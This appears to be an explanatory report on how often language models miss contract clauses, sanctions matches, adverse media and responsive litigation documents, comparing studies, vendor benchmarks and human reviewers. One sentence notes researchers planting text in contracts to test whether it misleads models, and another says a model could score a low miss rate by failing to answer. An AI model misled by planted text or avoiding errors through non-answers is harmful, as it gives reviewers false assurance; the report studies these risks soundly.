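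The harm from an irrelevant quotation depends on the clause. If the buyer's lawyers are looking for termination rights on a change of ownership, they lose only a moment reading it. But if they're worried that a contract has no cap on liability, a system that treats the quotation as a cap can mark the contract "cap found" and clear it, so they miss the uncapped liability. Gemini's tendency to return text would add caution to the search for termination rights, but it would be dangerous when checking for a missing cap unless a lawyer reads the quoted passage.

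The task is harder still when nobody names the missing item. Roy Choudhury and colleagues removed text in some of their alterations. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes for 63% of the ContractNLI agreements in which a removal created a conflict with the law, 69% of those with legally vague wording, and about 79% of those with legal inconsistencies or misused terms. GPT-4o-mini showed the same order, with 66% for removals and 69% to 77% for the others. This pattern would be expected if absences are harder to notice, but it's only suggestive, given the doubts about the test.

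Some omissions from a contract can be detected from its text. A capitalised term used without a definition shows that the definition is missing, but there may be nothing in the text to indicate a missing waiver. The usual remedy is to list in advance what each type of document should contain and ask about every item. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents, does something like this when it counts missing bidder qualifications as an error. Models seem to handle specific questions better than an open search, but a list can't help with an item that its writers forgot.

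### What an average accuracy hides

In October 2024 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard published *The RAG Report*, by Raini, Kennedy and colleagues, which tested how accurately versions of GPT-4 found 17 kinds of provision in CUAD contracts. The firm raised average accuracy from 74% to 95% by changing the wording of the prompts and the way the system searched the contracts, without training a model. Those versions of GPT-4 are now long out of date, and the size of the gain matters more today than the final figure because it shows how much a result can depend on the system around the model.

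The system cut each contract into pieces of 3,500 characters, with overlaps of 700 characters on either side. For each provision it ran a keyword search and a search by meaning, and passed the ten best pieces to the model in their original order. The prompts described each provision separately and listed words that deserved special attention. After the first answer, the system sent a second prompt accusing the model of missing something. Raini and colleagues found that this accusation, the keywords and the amount of text supplied were among the changes that helped most.

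Ten pieces come to at most about 49,000 characters, including overlaps. The longest contract in CUAD's test set has about 301,000, so the model would see no more than a sixth of it. If the model replied that this contract contains no exclusivity clause, that would mean only that the search had found none. In the firm's tests, the method still did better than giving GPT-4 the whole contract, because the model's performance fell as the text got longer.

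At 95% accuracy on 17 provisions, a model gets an average of 0.85 answers wrong per contract, compared with 4.4 at 74%. Accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers were misses or false finds, and if few contracts contain a provision, a model could reach 95% on it without ever finding it. The distinction matters more with the accusing prompt, because pushing a model to find more will probably also make it return more text that doesn't belong.

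The average also mixes easy provisions with hard ones. The 17 include governing law and the effective date, which contracts nearly always state in predictable words. High scores on those can offset a low score on change of control. The firm had a stake in a good result because it was building its own review platform and wanted to know whether it could do without an outside supplier. It reports similar results on its own documents but shows only the CUAD results.

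### Comparisons with lawyers

A recall of 65% or an accuracy of 95% is hard to judge without knowing how lawyers would do on the same contracts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models in *ContractEval* are approaching the level of junior legal assistants, but they told the models to act as junior assistants and didn't test any real ones. The marked clauses don't show how well people ordinarily perform either, because trained students marked them under supervision and with more time than a deal would allow. Studies of litigation documents show that experienced reviewers also disagree with one another.

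Tests that include lawyers have tended to come from companies with a product to sell. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) presents a benchmark from Harvey, which sells software to law firms. The benchmark compares Harvey's product with human lawyers and general models. Harvey built one of the systems being compared and also chose the contracts and the scoring, so a buyer has good reason to want the same comparison from someone else.

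micro1, which also has a commercial interest, worked with the company Crosby on RedlineBench, which compares 2026 models with attorneys in negotiations over software contracts. Each negotiation has four turns, and the two sides take turns to change the draft. The models fell clearly short of the attorneys. They chose the wrong points to contest and often accepted the other side's changes, whatever those changes did. Accepting a change has the same effect as clearing it, so this tendency would matter in any review where the other party wrote the text. Negotiation requires other skills too, and the result doesn't give a miss rate.

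Other vendors compare models only with each other. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) covers 11 models, 21 review guidelines and 3,282 head-to-head comparisons. LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, concludes that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026) explains how the judging in a benchmark of this kind works. An automated judge compares two answers twice, reversing their order the second time to remove the advantage of being read first. A system wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and legal experts check a sample. But a win shows only that one answer was better than the other, and both may have missed the same clause.

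### What the tests leave out

The CUAD contracts and their labels have been public for years. A model may have seen both in training, in which case part of its score reflects memory. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for writing their own private tests, although nobody else can check a private test. *ContractScrub* avoids part of the problem by adding new labels and new errors to old contracts. No published result shows how much memory contributes to the scores above, but any effect would make them too high as a guide to performance on a confidential data room, whose contracts the model has never seen.

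Most of the tests also ask one question about one contract, but in a real deal a later amendment may delete the liability cap that the model correctly found in the original agreement. Newer tests are closer to the actual work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives a system one of 50 CUAD contracts and a whole company policy, and requires a verdict, a list of violations and a separate list of clauses too ambiguous to decide. Chen and colleagues describe an internal Thomson Reuters test with 392 questions about a collection of 7,324 documents, in which the system must first find the relevant documents. This is closer to due diligence, but the company designed the test itself and another language model marks the answers.

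Base rates also differ between the tests and real reviews. About 30% of the questions in CUAD's test set have an answer, and *ContractScrub* inserted plenty of errors of each kind. A buyer's lawyers looking for a clause that appears in one contract out of a hundred should expect much lower precision than in the tests.

The companies wrote these contracts for each other and for the regulator, and the lawyers who inserted errors wanted to see whether a model would find them. Neither group was trying to mislead a model, so the miss rates above cover only mistakes that models make without being deliberately misled. Researchers have begun planting text in CUAD contracts to test whether it misleads models, which the original labels can't measure.

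## Tests on sanctions and other compliance alerts

When a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, a first-level analyst may clear the alert only if there is positive evidence that the customer and the listed person are different people. If the record has too little information to decide, the alert goes to a more senior, second-level investigator.

Nearly all real alerts are false, which makes misses hard to measure. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening agent at the payment service TikTok Pay that was tested on 11,846 real cases in which a customer had matched a watchlist entry. Only 156 of these (1.3%) were true matches, so a miss rate of 1% would mean one or two missed customers, and 3% would mean four or five. The paper does measure misses, but its data are private, so nobody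 else can check the result.

### A test with invented customers

In November 2026, Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, published a test that avoids both problems by using invented customers and public lists. The watchlist had 7,103 entries for individuals on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of the 12,200 customers, 1,200 were listed persons under names that a Turkish bank might record: the exact name, an alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, a Turkish version of a Cyrillic name, a changed word order or a typing error. Half of them had a date of birth that matched the list, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, which the bank's policy is to ignore.

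The 11,000 innocent customers included namesakes of a listed person born at least five years before or after that person. Others shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different but similar-looking family name. The rest represented the general population.

A fuzzy search, which scores how similar two spellings are, raised 5,823 alerts. A second search used embeddings, which represent names as numbers so that similar names get similar numbers, and brought the total to 7,383. Three open-weight models then judged each alert under the same written policy. A bank can run open-weight models on its own computers, which matters in Türkiye because banks there must keep their main systems in the country.

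Three fixed rules were applied to the same alerts. One escalated everything, and another escalated only exact matches on date of birth. The third, called the date rule below, cleared alerts whose dates conflicted under the policy and escalated the rest. Huyut registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before any model was given the study data. The results below are for the fuzzy search alone and give misses as a share of the 1,117 listed persons it found.

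| Reviewer | Listed persons missed | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0.0% | 135.5 |
| Exact date only | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The date rule alone removes 82% of the unnecessary work at the second level. It can't clear customers who share a listed person's date of birth and have a similar family name, because that requires a judgment about the name. The models saved further work by clearing such customers. Gemma escalated 7 innocent customers, compared with 298 for the date rule, and it also appeared to miss fewer listed persons.

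### How 21 faulty customers changed the result

The date rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was meant to have a conflicting date of birth. Huyut traced all its misses to a mistake in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program changed one digit of the day of birth. If this produced day 0 or a day above 28, it used the 18th instead, so a birth date on the 31st could move to the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. The mistake affected 21 listed persons, and the fuzzy search had raised alerts for 20 of them.

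The policy called for clearing all 20 alerts, but the scoring counted clearing them as a miss and escalating them as a success. The date rule cleared all 20. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19.

A model passed the registered safety test if the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate minus the date rule's lay entirely below 2 percentage points. The rule had 20 misses, all from the faulty customers. The models had about as many, so all three passed. Without those customers, the rule has no misses and none of the models passes.

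| Model | Misses among all 1,117 | Difference from date rule, in points | Misses among the 1,097 sound cases | Difference from date rule, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | +0.1 (−1.1 to +1.3) | 21 | +1.9 (+1.2 to +2.9) |
| Qwen | 25 | +0.4 (−0.7 to +1.7) | 24 | +2.2 (+1.4 to +3.2) |
| Gemma | 17 | −0.3 (−1.4 to +0.8) | 17 | +1.6 (+0.9 to +2.5) |

The corrected intervals all lie above zero, which is good evidence that the models miss more listed persons than the date rule on these customers. The test doesn't show whether the true difference is below 2 points. Huyut made the correction after seeing the results and did not rerun the models on repaired customers. The corrected analysis is still more believable, because it removes only cases with a wrong answer key. An earlier, smaller pilot also contained two faulty customers, which raised the date rule's miss rate from zero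 to 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate then.

### How each model went wrong

All three models correctly classified the dates as matching, nearly matching or conflicting in more than 98% of alerts. Their errors had different causes.

Of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 20 involved a small discrepancy in dates. In 18 cases it called the dates conflicting, although such discrepancies are not conflicts under the policy. It also escalated all 20 of the faulty customers, whose dates did conflict, so it wasn't simply too strict.

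Eleven of Gemma's 17 misses came from treating the customer's name as different, typically because of a changed word order or a typing error. Gemma also cleared more innocent customers with similar family names than any other model. A model that readily treats two names as different will tend to make such misses and also clear more innocent customers. But a model can clear many innocent customers without making many of these misses. Qwen escalated 71% fewer innocent customers than the date rule, and only one of its misses came from treating the name as different.

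Qwen's main fault was making decisions that contradicted its own assessments, which happened in 17 of its 24 misses. It usually described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, which under the policy means escalating, and then cleared the alert. Such contradictions were rare overall, as the models' decisions agreed with their own assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts. Someone who read only the written reason would find a correct analysis and might not notice the wrong decision. Software can catch this fault easily, because the model returns the name assessment, the date assessment and the decision as separate fields. Escalating every contradiction would have cut Qwen's misses from 24 to 7 on the same data.

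### Listed persons the name search never found

The fuzzy search, which ran before any model, missed 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, more than three times as many as any model cleared. It found every listed person who appeared under an exact name, an alias or a changed word order, and 99% of those with typing errors. It found 90.5% of the Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names but only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Gemma escalated 98.5% of the listed persons that reached it, but only 91.7% of all those in the test. The overall figure depends on the test's equal mix of six name types, and a bank with few customers of Arabic or Slavic origin would miss fewer listed persons.

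Adding embeddings raised the share found to 96% for the Cyrillic names, whose list entries often include the original script, but only to 74% for the Arabic ones. The search found 22 more listed persons but also produced 1,560 more alerts. The date rule then cleared some of those 22, because in this version it also cleared alerts with a low fuzzy score. A bank that improves its search therefore also has to check that the next step doesn't discard the new matches.

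*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes a real miss of this kind. In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at a division of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled the person's name differently from the sanctions list, with letter changes common in transliterated Russian, and the screening software raised no alert.

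A separate check for politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held prominent public office, did raise an alert, because it used a commercial list that included that spelling of the customer's name. The employee who reviewed the alert found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The account stayed open for another four days and received £75,000. OFSI fined the bank £160,000. Both the name search and the human reviewer had failed, and the bank had not explicitly instructed staff to send every possible sanctions link to a specialist team.

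### Matching pairs of records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) measured missed matches on real records. OpenSanctions combines 293 public sources, including sanctions lists and company registers, into one database. Its analysts decide whether two records describe the same person, company or ship. Smith and colleagues released 755,540 labelled pairs and tested a rule-based matcher and several models on samples of them. Their basic prompt instructed the models to treat two records as the same unless they found an explicit conflict, which is close to what a sanctions policy requires. The last column in the table is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions.

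| Method | Same entity, judged different | Different entities, judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 3% |

GPT-4o missed only slightly more matches than the rule-based matcher and raised far fewer false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed almost 14 times as many as the rule-based matcher, but it still beat the matcher on the paper's main score, F1, by 95.5% to 91.3%, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A bank that used F1 to choose between those two would therefore miss many more matches in return for having fewer false ones to review.

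The models missed matches mainly because they failed to connect names in different scripts or treated trivial errors, such as a date off by one, as proof that two records were different. DeepSeek also made the second mistake in Huyut's test, so that mistake isn't limited to DeepSeek or to invented customers.

The test probably understates how often the models would miss matches when screening people. Software generated a third of the pairs, for example by merging two records of the same political post after an analyst had matched the politician. These make up 44% of the matching pairs. If both models got all of them right, Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 14% of the matches that analysts had judged, and GPT-4o missed about 1.6%. The test also included only pairs selected by a search for shared features, so the miss rates leave out any matches the search didn't find.

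Small models can do much worse when the script changes. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models can connect a person's aliases, birth names and pseudonyms. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs written in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when the same names were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. It still rejected nearly all the pairs that didn't match, so its score on a test made up mostly of innocent customers would barely have changed.

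### Dividing the work between rules and models

The models compared dates incorrectly in 1% to 2% of alerts, an error that a fixed rule avoids. But they can often distinguish a variant of a family name from a different family name, which isn't possible with a spelling score. Huyut therefore suggests using a rule to decide whether the dates conflict and using the model only to judge the name. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only when it was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one.

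Nobody has tested this arrangement, but the error counts give a rough idea of how well it could work. Excluding misses in which the model misread the date or contradicted itself, DeepSeek would have 3 misses out of 1,097, Qwen 1 and Gemma 11. These are best-case figures, because a model asked only about names might make other mistakes. The condition about near-transliterations would also reduce the savings, most of which came from clearing people whose names resembled a listed one.

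Rules can also limit which cases reach a model. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared models with fuzzy matching on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists, using GPT-4o to write variants that should match and lookalikes that shouldn't. The larger models raised 92% fewer false alerts than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower, at about 0.45 seconds per comparison. At that speed, comparing each of Huyut's 12,200 customers with all 7,103 list entries one after another would take more than a year.

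Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that uses a language model only for pairs of names that simpler checks can't settle. Identical names count as a match, as do pairs with a fuzzy-matching score above 98 out of 100, while pairs that score below 45 count as different. The cascade cut the running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The cascade clears the least similar names by a fixed rule, without a model checking them. Its lower limit of 45 worked on the data that Allen and Hatfield used to choose it, but those data came from ten Western countries and contained no names of individuals, because phonetic transliteration was outside the study. The cascade is therefore untested on the kind of name that Huyut's fuzzy search missed most often. A bank would have to test such a limit on transliterated names of listed persons before relying on it.

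### How far the invented customers carry over

The date rule scored perfectly in the corrected analysis because Huyut gave every listed customer a correct or nearly correct date of birth. A real customer on the list might give a false date, or the list might record the wrong year, and the rule would then clear them every time. Comparing the models with the rule shows how well the models follow the policy, but not how well the policy catches people who lie about their age.

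The miss rates also depend on the mix of customers. Half the listed persons had a small error in their date of birth, probably a far larger share than in a bank's records. Among those with accurate dates, DeepSeek missed 1 of 558, Gemma 8 and Qwen 15. DeepSeek might therefore be the safest of the three for a bank with accurate records, although Gemma had the lowest miss rate overall.

Listed persons were also far more common than they would be among real alerts. Among 10,000 alerts with TikTok Pay's share of true matches, about 132 would concern a listed person. At their measured miss rates, the models would wrongly clear two or three of these. A random check of 300 of the more than 8,000 cleared alerts would most likely find none of them. Each could still be a breach of sanctions law, so the weight a bank gives to a miss matters a great deal here.

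The models were of moderate size, and Huyut ran them with reasoning disabled, so they answered without first working through the case at length. Larger or reasoning models might do better, but in Smith and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 Pro, which did use reasoning, missed slightly more matches than GPT-4o, though on only 800 pairs. Huyut dropped a fourth model, GLM-5.3, after the pilot because its hidden reasoning used up the space for its answer, and only 59% of its replies were readable. Unreadable replies count as escalations, so a model like this could achieve a low miss rate by failing to answer.

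Researchers could repeat the test with stronger models, since the lists are public and Huyut has released the code and customer records. The test covers only individuals with a recorded date of birth, so companies and ships would need a separate one.

### Screening tools with no count of misses

Banks also search the news for reports that link a customer to crime, which they call adverse media screening. A bank that clears a customer is claiming that no such report exists. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, tested an agent that searches the web for a name and reads the top ten results. For each page, a model scores how likely the page is to describe a person of that name, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. A final call to the model turns these scores into a single risk score between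 0 and 1.

Chernakov and colleagues ran the agent with three models on four groups of people. Prolific computer scientists, whom they assumed to be harmless, had average scores of 0.02 to 0.03. Politically exposed persons averaged 0.06 to 0.09, people on regulators' warning lists about 0.17, and people under US sanctions 0.73 to 0.86.

These averages differ between the groups, but they don't show how many people the agent would miss, because Chernakov and colleagues set no score above which it flags a customer. The researchers also don't report how many people they tested. An average of 0.73 could mean that most sanctioned people scored about 0.73, or that 73% scored 1 and 27% scored 0. The results for people on warning lists are more worrying, because their average was below 0.18, so at most 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or higher. A bank that flagged customers at 0.5 would clear at least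 64% of these people, whom regulators had warned about, fined or banned.

The agent can also miss reports for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. It uses only English sources, skips pages it can't parse, and considers only the first ten search results. The identity check tests only whether a page describes someone with the customer's name, so an article about a namesake could raise an innocent customer's score.

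*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a much larger compliance audit, which used fixed rules and language models to sort 56,198 web pages by whether they needed a closer check for medical, legal or editorial problems. The system sent 18,215 pages to in-depth review and gave the other 37,983 a lower priority. No person judged a sample of the lower-priority pages, so this audit also has no estimate of the share of problem pages the system missed.

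Möller had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 300 of the lower-priority pages, chosen mostly from the riskier kinds. Gemini reported a possible problem on 100 of them and rated 42 serious enough to be candidates for review. It reported only one among the 30 pages chosen for their generally low risk, so the one-third figure can't be applied to all the lower-priority pages. Gemini could also be wrong about any of the pages. Still, the result shows that a low priority didn't guarantee that a page was free of problems.

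In a separate check, Möller had two other models judge 182 cases that the system had already flagged. They agreed on 75.8% of them. In 42 of the 44 disagreements, one model rated the case as having little review value while the other recommended keeping it or checking its sources. If the system had used only one of these models to decide what to drop, the outcome for nearly a quarter of the cases would have depended on which one it used. Even when the models agree, they can both be wrong, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

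## Comparisons with human reviewers on litigation documents

Most of the contract tests did not compare models with working reviewers on the same documents, but a few litigation studies did. In the most detailed one, from June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP reviewed 45,004 documents twice, once with a language model and once with 24 people using older ranking software. The firm reported that the model found far more of the responsive documents. Two researchers who had developed some of the older methods later reanalysed the data and concluded that the two reviews were about equally good.

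### How technology-assisted review works

In the older form of technology-assisted review, lawyers judge a training sample and the software classifies the rest. In the newer form, continuous active learning, the software ranks all the documents, and people read from the top and decide which are responsive. Each decision improves the ranking of the unread documents. People stop when responsive documents become rare, and leave the rest unread. This process can therefore miss a responsive document because the software ranked it too low or because someone read it and rejected it.

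Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study offered evidence that such software could produce better results than having people read everything, while requiring them to read only a small fraction of the collection. On search topics from a benchmark of 569,034 emails, results ranged from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) tested a leading vendor's tool against continuous active learning and found that the vendor's tool did worse on recall, precision, effort and cost. A language model that outperforms one such product therefore may not outperform the best of the older methods.

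*Beyond the Bar* (Yang et al., 2024) was the first study to test a language model in a live legal matter using the kind of written protocol that human reviewers receive. GPT-4 reached 96% recall and 60% precision. According to DLA Piper (2026), a US court has since described Relativity's aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review". Below, that term refers only to the older software.

### The Redgrave study

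The documents came from a public archive of the opioid industry's internal files. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on marketing medicines and on controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales wasn't enough. In one review, a lawyer spent about 18 hours writing prompts for aiR. In the other, the 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours over seven business days working through documents in the order set by Relativity's ranking software. They worked for the review company Cimplifi, which says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

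An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's results and judged 73 of them responsive. The percentages below are measured against his decisions, and the counts are calculated from the percentages.

| | aiR | Team with ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Sample documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Misses | 9 | 26 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
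| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The two intervals for recall don't overlap, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. In the full collection, aiR would have missed about 400 of some 3,300 responsive documents, and the team nearly 1,200. But aiR also raised more false flags, about five for each extra responsive document it found. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Keeling, who led the study at Redgrave, argues in *Results Are In* that the trade is often worthwhile when the stakes are high.

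Keeling and three colleagues announced the result in the trade article *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert* (TAR is technology-assisted review). Relativity, which sells both products in the comparison, promotes the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, promising a 98% reduction in review hours.

### Two workflows with different tasks

Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. In the team's workflow, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer then marked it responsive. For aiR, the software's flag was enough, without human review. The reviewers eventually read all 45,004 documents, including 10,595 that the ranking software hadn't selected, so Cormack and Grossman could score both workflows both ways.

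| | Recall of aiR | Recall of the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| A document counts only if a reviewer also marked it responsive | 59.5% | 64% |
| Every document the software selected counts | 88% | 97.2% |

The gap of about five points in the first row amounts to three or four documents in the sample, too few to show that either workflow is better. The row is also a poor measure of the software, because the reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. Even perfect software could have reached only about 66%.

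In the second row, the ranking software leads after selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. Choosing that many at random would have given a recall of about 76%. The software's precision would have been only about 9%, compared with 29% for aiR. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that most people would consider using the software this way disproportionate because of the cost of the review. The 97.2% is therefore weak evidence that the ranking software classifies documents as well as aiR does.

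A third method they added, scalable continuous active learning, provides a better comparison. They trained it on the reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents, none from the expert's sample, and repeated this 20 times. The method ranks the whole collection and estimates recall and precision at each cutoff. It performed about as well as aiR at both cutoffs aiR offers. At the Redgrave team's pace, 2,000 decisions would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, which is more than the lawyer spent on aiR but far less than 1,123 hours. Once the documents were in numerical form, training and running the model took eight seconds.

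Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they also have a stake in the outcome. They ran it after the study ended, on decisions that already existed. It still matched aiR, even though it learned from reviewers who disagreed with the expert about many documents. It agreed with the expert slightly more often than those reviewers did, possibly because training on many decisions smooths out some individual errors.

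Redgrave is right that aiR, with 18 hours of a lawyer's time, found more of the documents that this expert considered responsive than a conventional team found in 1,123 hours. But the study doesn't show that language models outperform technology-assisted review (TAR) in general. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron likewise accepts that aiR beat one traditional set-up but not that it is "better than TAR".

The 88% recall also doesn't apply when people check the flags. Keeling describes the flagged documents as candidates for human review. The full collection would have about 10,000 of them, and the Redgrave reviewers would have needed about 250 to 330 hours to read them. They would also have rejected about a third of the responsive documents that aiR found, lowering recall to 59.5%. A team could miss fewer responsive documents by keeping every document that either aiR or a reviewer marked responsive.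 On these figures, that would raise recall to about 94%, but people would have to read the whole collection and there would be more false flags.

These results come from one legal matter, one team and one set of prompts. The collection is a small, non-random part of an archive of 1.4 million documents, and aiR may have benefited from the extensive public commentary on the opioid litigation. Redgrave keeps its prompts confidential. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what running aiR would cost, so they could compare the human work each method required but not the full cost.

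### Why the team's own check reported 100%

Before anyone compared its work with the expert's, the team ran a standard quality check, sampling the documents it had set aside and looking for responsive ones. According to Cameron, the check put recall at 100%, while the expert's sample later put it at 64%.

The team's check couldn't find most of the misses because reviewers had already read and rejected those documents. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, it is left out of the production and the standard check never covers it. The team's check must therefore have covered only documents that no reviewer had read. According to Cormack and Grossman's figures, the ranking software selected 71 of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample, and the team marked 47 of those 71 responsive. Reviewers had therefore read and rejected 24 of the team's 26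 misses, and the software hadn't selected the other two for review.

Scaled up to the collection, that is about 1,080 missed relevant documents among those the team read and rejected, and 90 among those it didn't read. A larger sample of unread documents would have made the estimate of 90 more precise but given no information about the 1,080. Better ranking software wouldn't have improved recall much, although it might have reduced the team's reading.

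Each wrong rejection also goes back to the software as a training example, which may push similar documents so far down the ranking that reviewers never see them. This seems to have done little harm here, probably because the team read three quarters of the collection.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing one random sample from the entire collection, including documents people have already read, and giving it to qualified readers who don't know the earlier decisions. Three of the five authors work for Relativity. Their method would have included the rejected documents in the check. But reviewers with the same understanding of the request would probably have rejected many of the same documents again, and the estimate would still have been too high. The expert's sample exposed the problem because it was drawn from the whole collection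 and judged by someone outside the team.

### How much human reviewers disagree

The team's 64% may reflect a different understanding of the request from the expert's, rather than carelessness. Researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents that both mark responsive divided by the number that at least one marks. In the Redgrave sample, the expert marked 73 documents and the reviewers about 124, with 48 in common. At least one side marked 149 documents, so the overlap is 48/149, or 0.32.

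Overlap sets a limit on the scores that anyone can expect. Suppose two reviewers each mark *n* documents and agree on *c* of them. The overlap *J* is then *c*/(2*n* − *c*), and the recall of one reviewer, scored against the other, is

*c*/*n* = 2*J*/(1 + *J*).

The last column of the table shows the results of applying this formula to figures that Cormack and Grossman collected. When two reviewers mark different numbers of documents, either recall or precision is higher than the value shown, and the other is lower.

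| Whose decisions | Overlap | Recall if both mark equally many |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and two later teams, documents for the US Department of Justice | 0.16 | 27% to 28% |
| Retired analysts judging the same documents | 0.30 to 0.35 | 46% to 52% |
| Redgrave's expert and the first-pass reviewers | 0.32 | 49% |
| A state archivist and the same archivist at another time | 0.60 to 0.81 | 75% to 89% |

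The archivist's figures are the most useful for judging software. He knew the material well and applied his own standards, but he would have scored only 75% to 89% against himself. A model's score of 88% against one person's single reading could therefore be close to the highest that such a test can give, at least for recall. Some of the model's apparent errors may also be on documents that the same person would have judged differently on another day.

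aiR's overlap with the expert, another test of the phrase "nearly expert", depends on which documents count as flagged. The setting that produced the 88% recall counts borderline documents and files with processing errors as flagged. In that setting the overlap was 0.28, lower than the reviewers' 0.32, because aiR raised so many false flags. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that aiR rated responsive or highly responsive, the overlap rose to 0.42, higher than for the reviewers or for the method trained on their decisions (0.36). The stricter setting has somewhat lower recall, so a buyer can't expect the 88% and the 0.42 from the same run.

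Cormack and Grossman don't conclude that human judgments are worthless. Two reviewers can disagree and both be reasonable, and scoring two methods against the same person's judgments still allows a comparison if both methods are used for the same task. But a difference of a few points may only show whose reading of the request was closer to the expert's. The lawyer who wrote aiR's prompts also interpreted the request, and another lawyer's prompts might have given a different result with the same model.

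### When the expert saw the tool's reasoning

After finishing his sample, the Redgrave expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had flagged but he had judged not responsive. This time he could see aiR's explanation and the passages it cited. He changed 10 documents to responsive and six to "borderline", and kept his original decision on the other 135.

Keeling presents the 10 changed documents as responsive ones that the expert had overlooked and aiR had helped to find. If so, the expert had originally found 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same share as aiR. But Cameron points out that the changes can't show whether the expert corrected a mistake or gave in to a convincing argument. No second expert judged the 10 documents independently, so the only evidence that the new decisions were better is that the expert made them after reading aiR's arguments for them.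 People may scrutinise polished machine output less than they should, a tendency known as automation bias.

The expert might also have changed some decisions because he was reading the documents a second time, as the archivist did, and not because aiR corrected or persuaded him. To measure this, Redgrave could have had him reread a similar set of documents without aiR's explanations. It could then have asked another expert, who had seen no machine output, to judge every document on which the first expert changed his decision.

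The expert also took a second look only at documents that aiR had judged responsive and he had cleared. He didn't reconsider those that he had judged responsive and aiR had cleared, although aiR's reasoning might have changed his mind about some of them too. He didn't return to the hundreds of documents that both had cleared either, so any responsive documents they both missed would have gone unnoticed.

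A selective second look can only improve aiR's recall, because the only documents it could add to the responsive set are ones aiR had flagged. If all 10 changes are counted, aiR's recall rises from 64 out of 73 to 74 out of 83, or 89%. The team's recall could be anywhere from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of those 10 documents it had also marked responsive. The headline figures don't have this problem because they use the expert's original decisions.

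The 10 changes matter more for practice than for the scores. Keeling recommends using aiR's analysis to help experts reconsider close decisions. Doing so would recover documents that careful readers miss if the changes were corrections, but would make the expert a less independent check on the tool if they resulted from persuasion.

### A second study, with 1,600 documents

Redgrave lawyers also tested aiR on documents from a client's closed regulatory matter. The final article, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. These figures replace the 89% and 85% in a pre-publication excerpt, which was marked as subject to revision.

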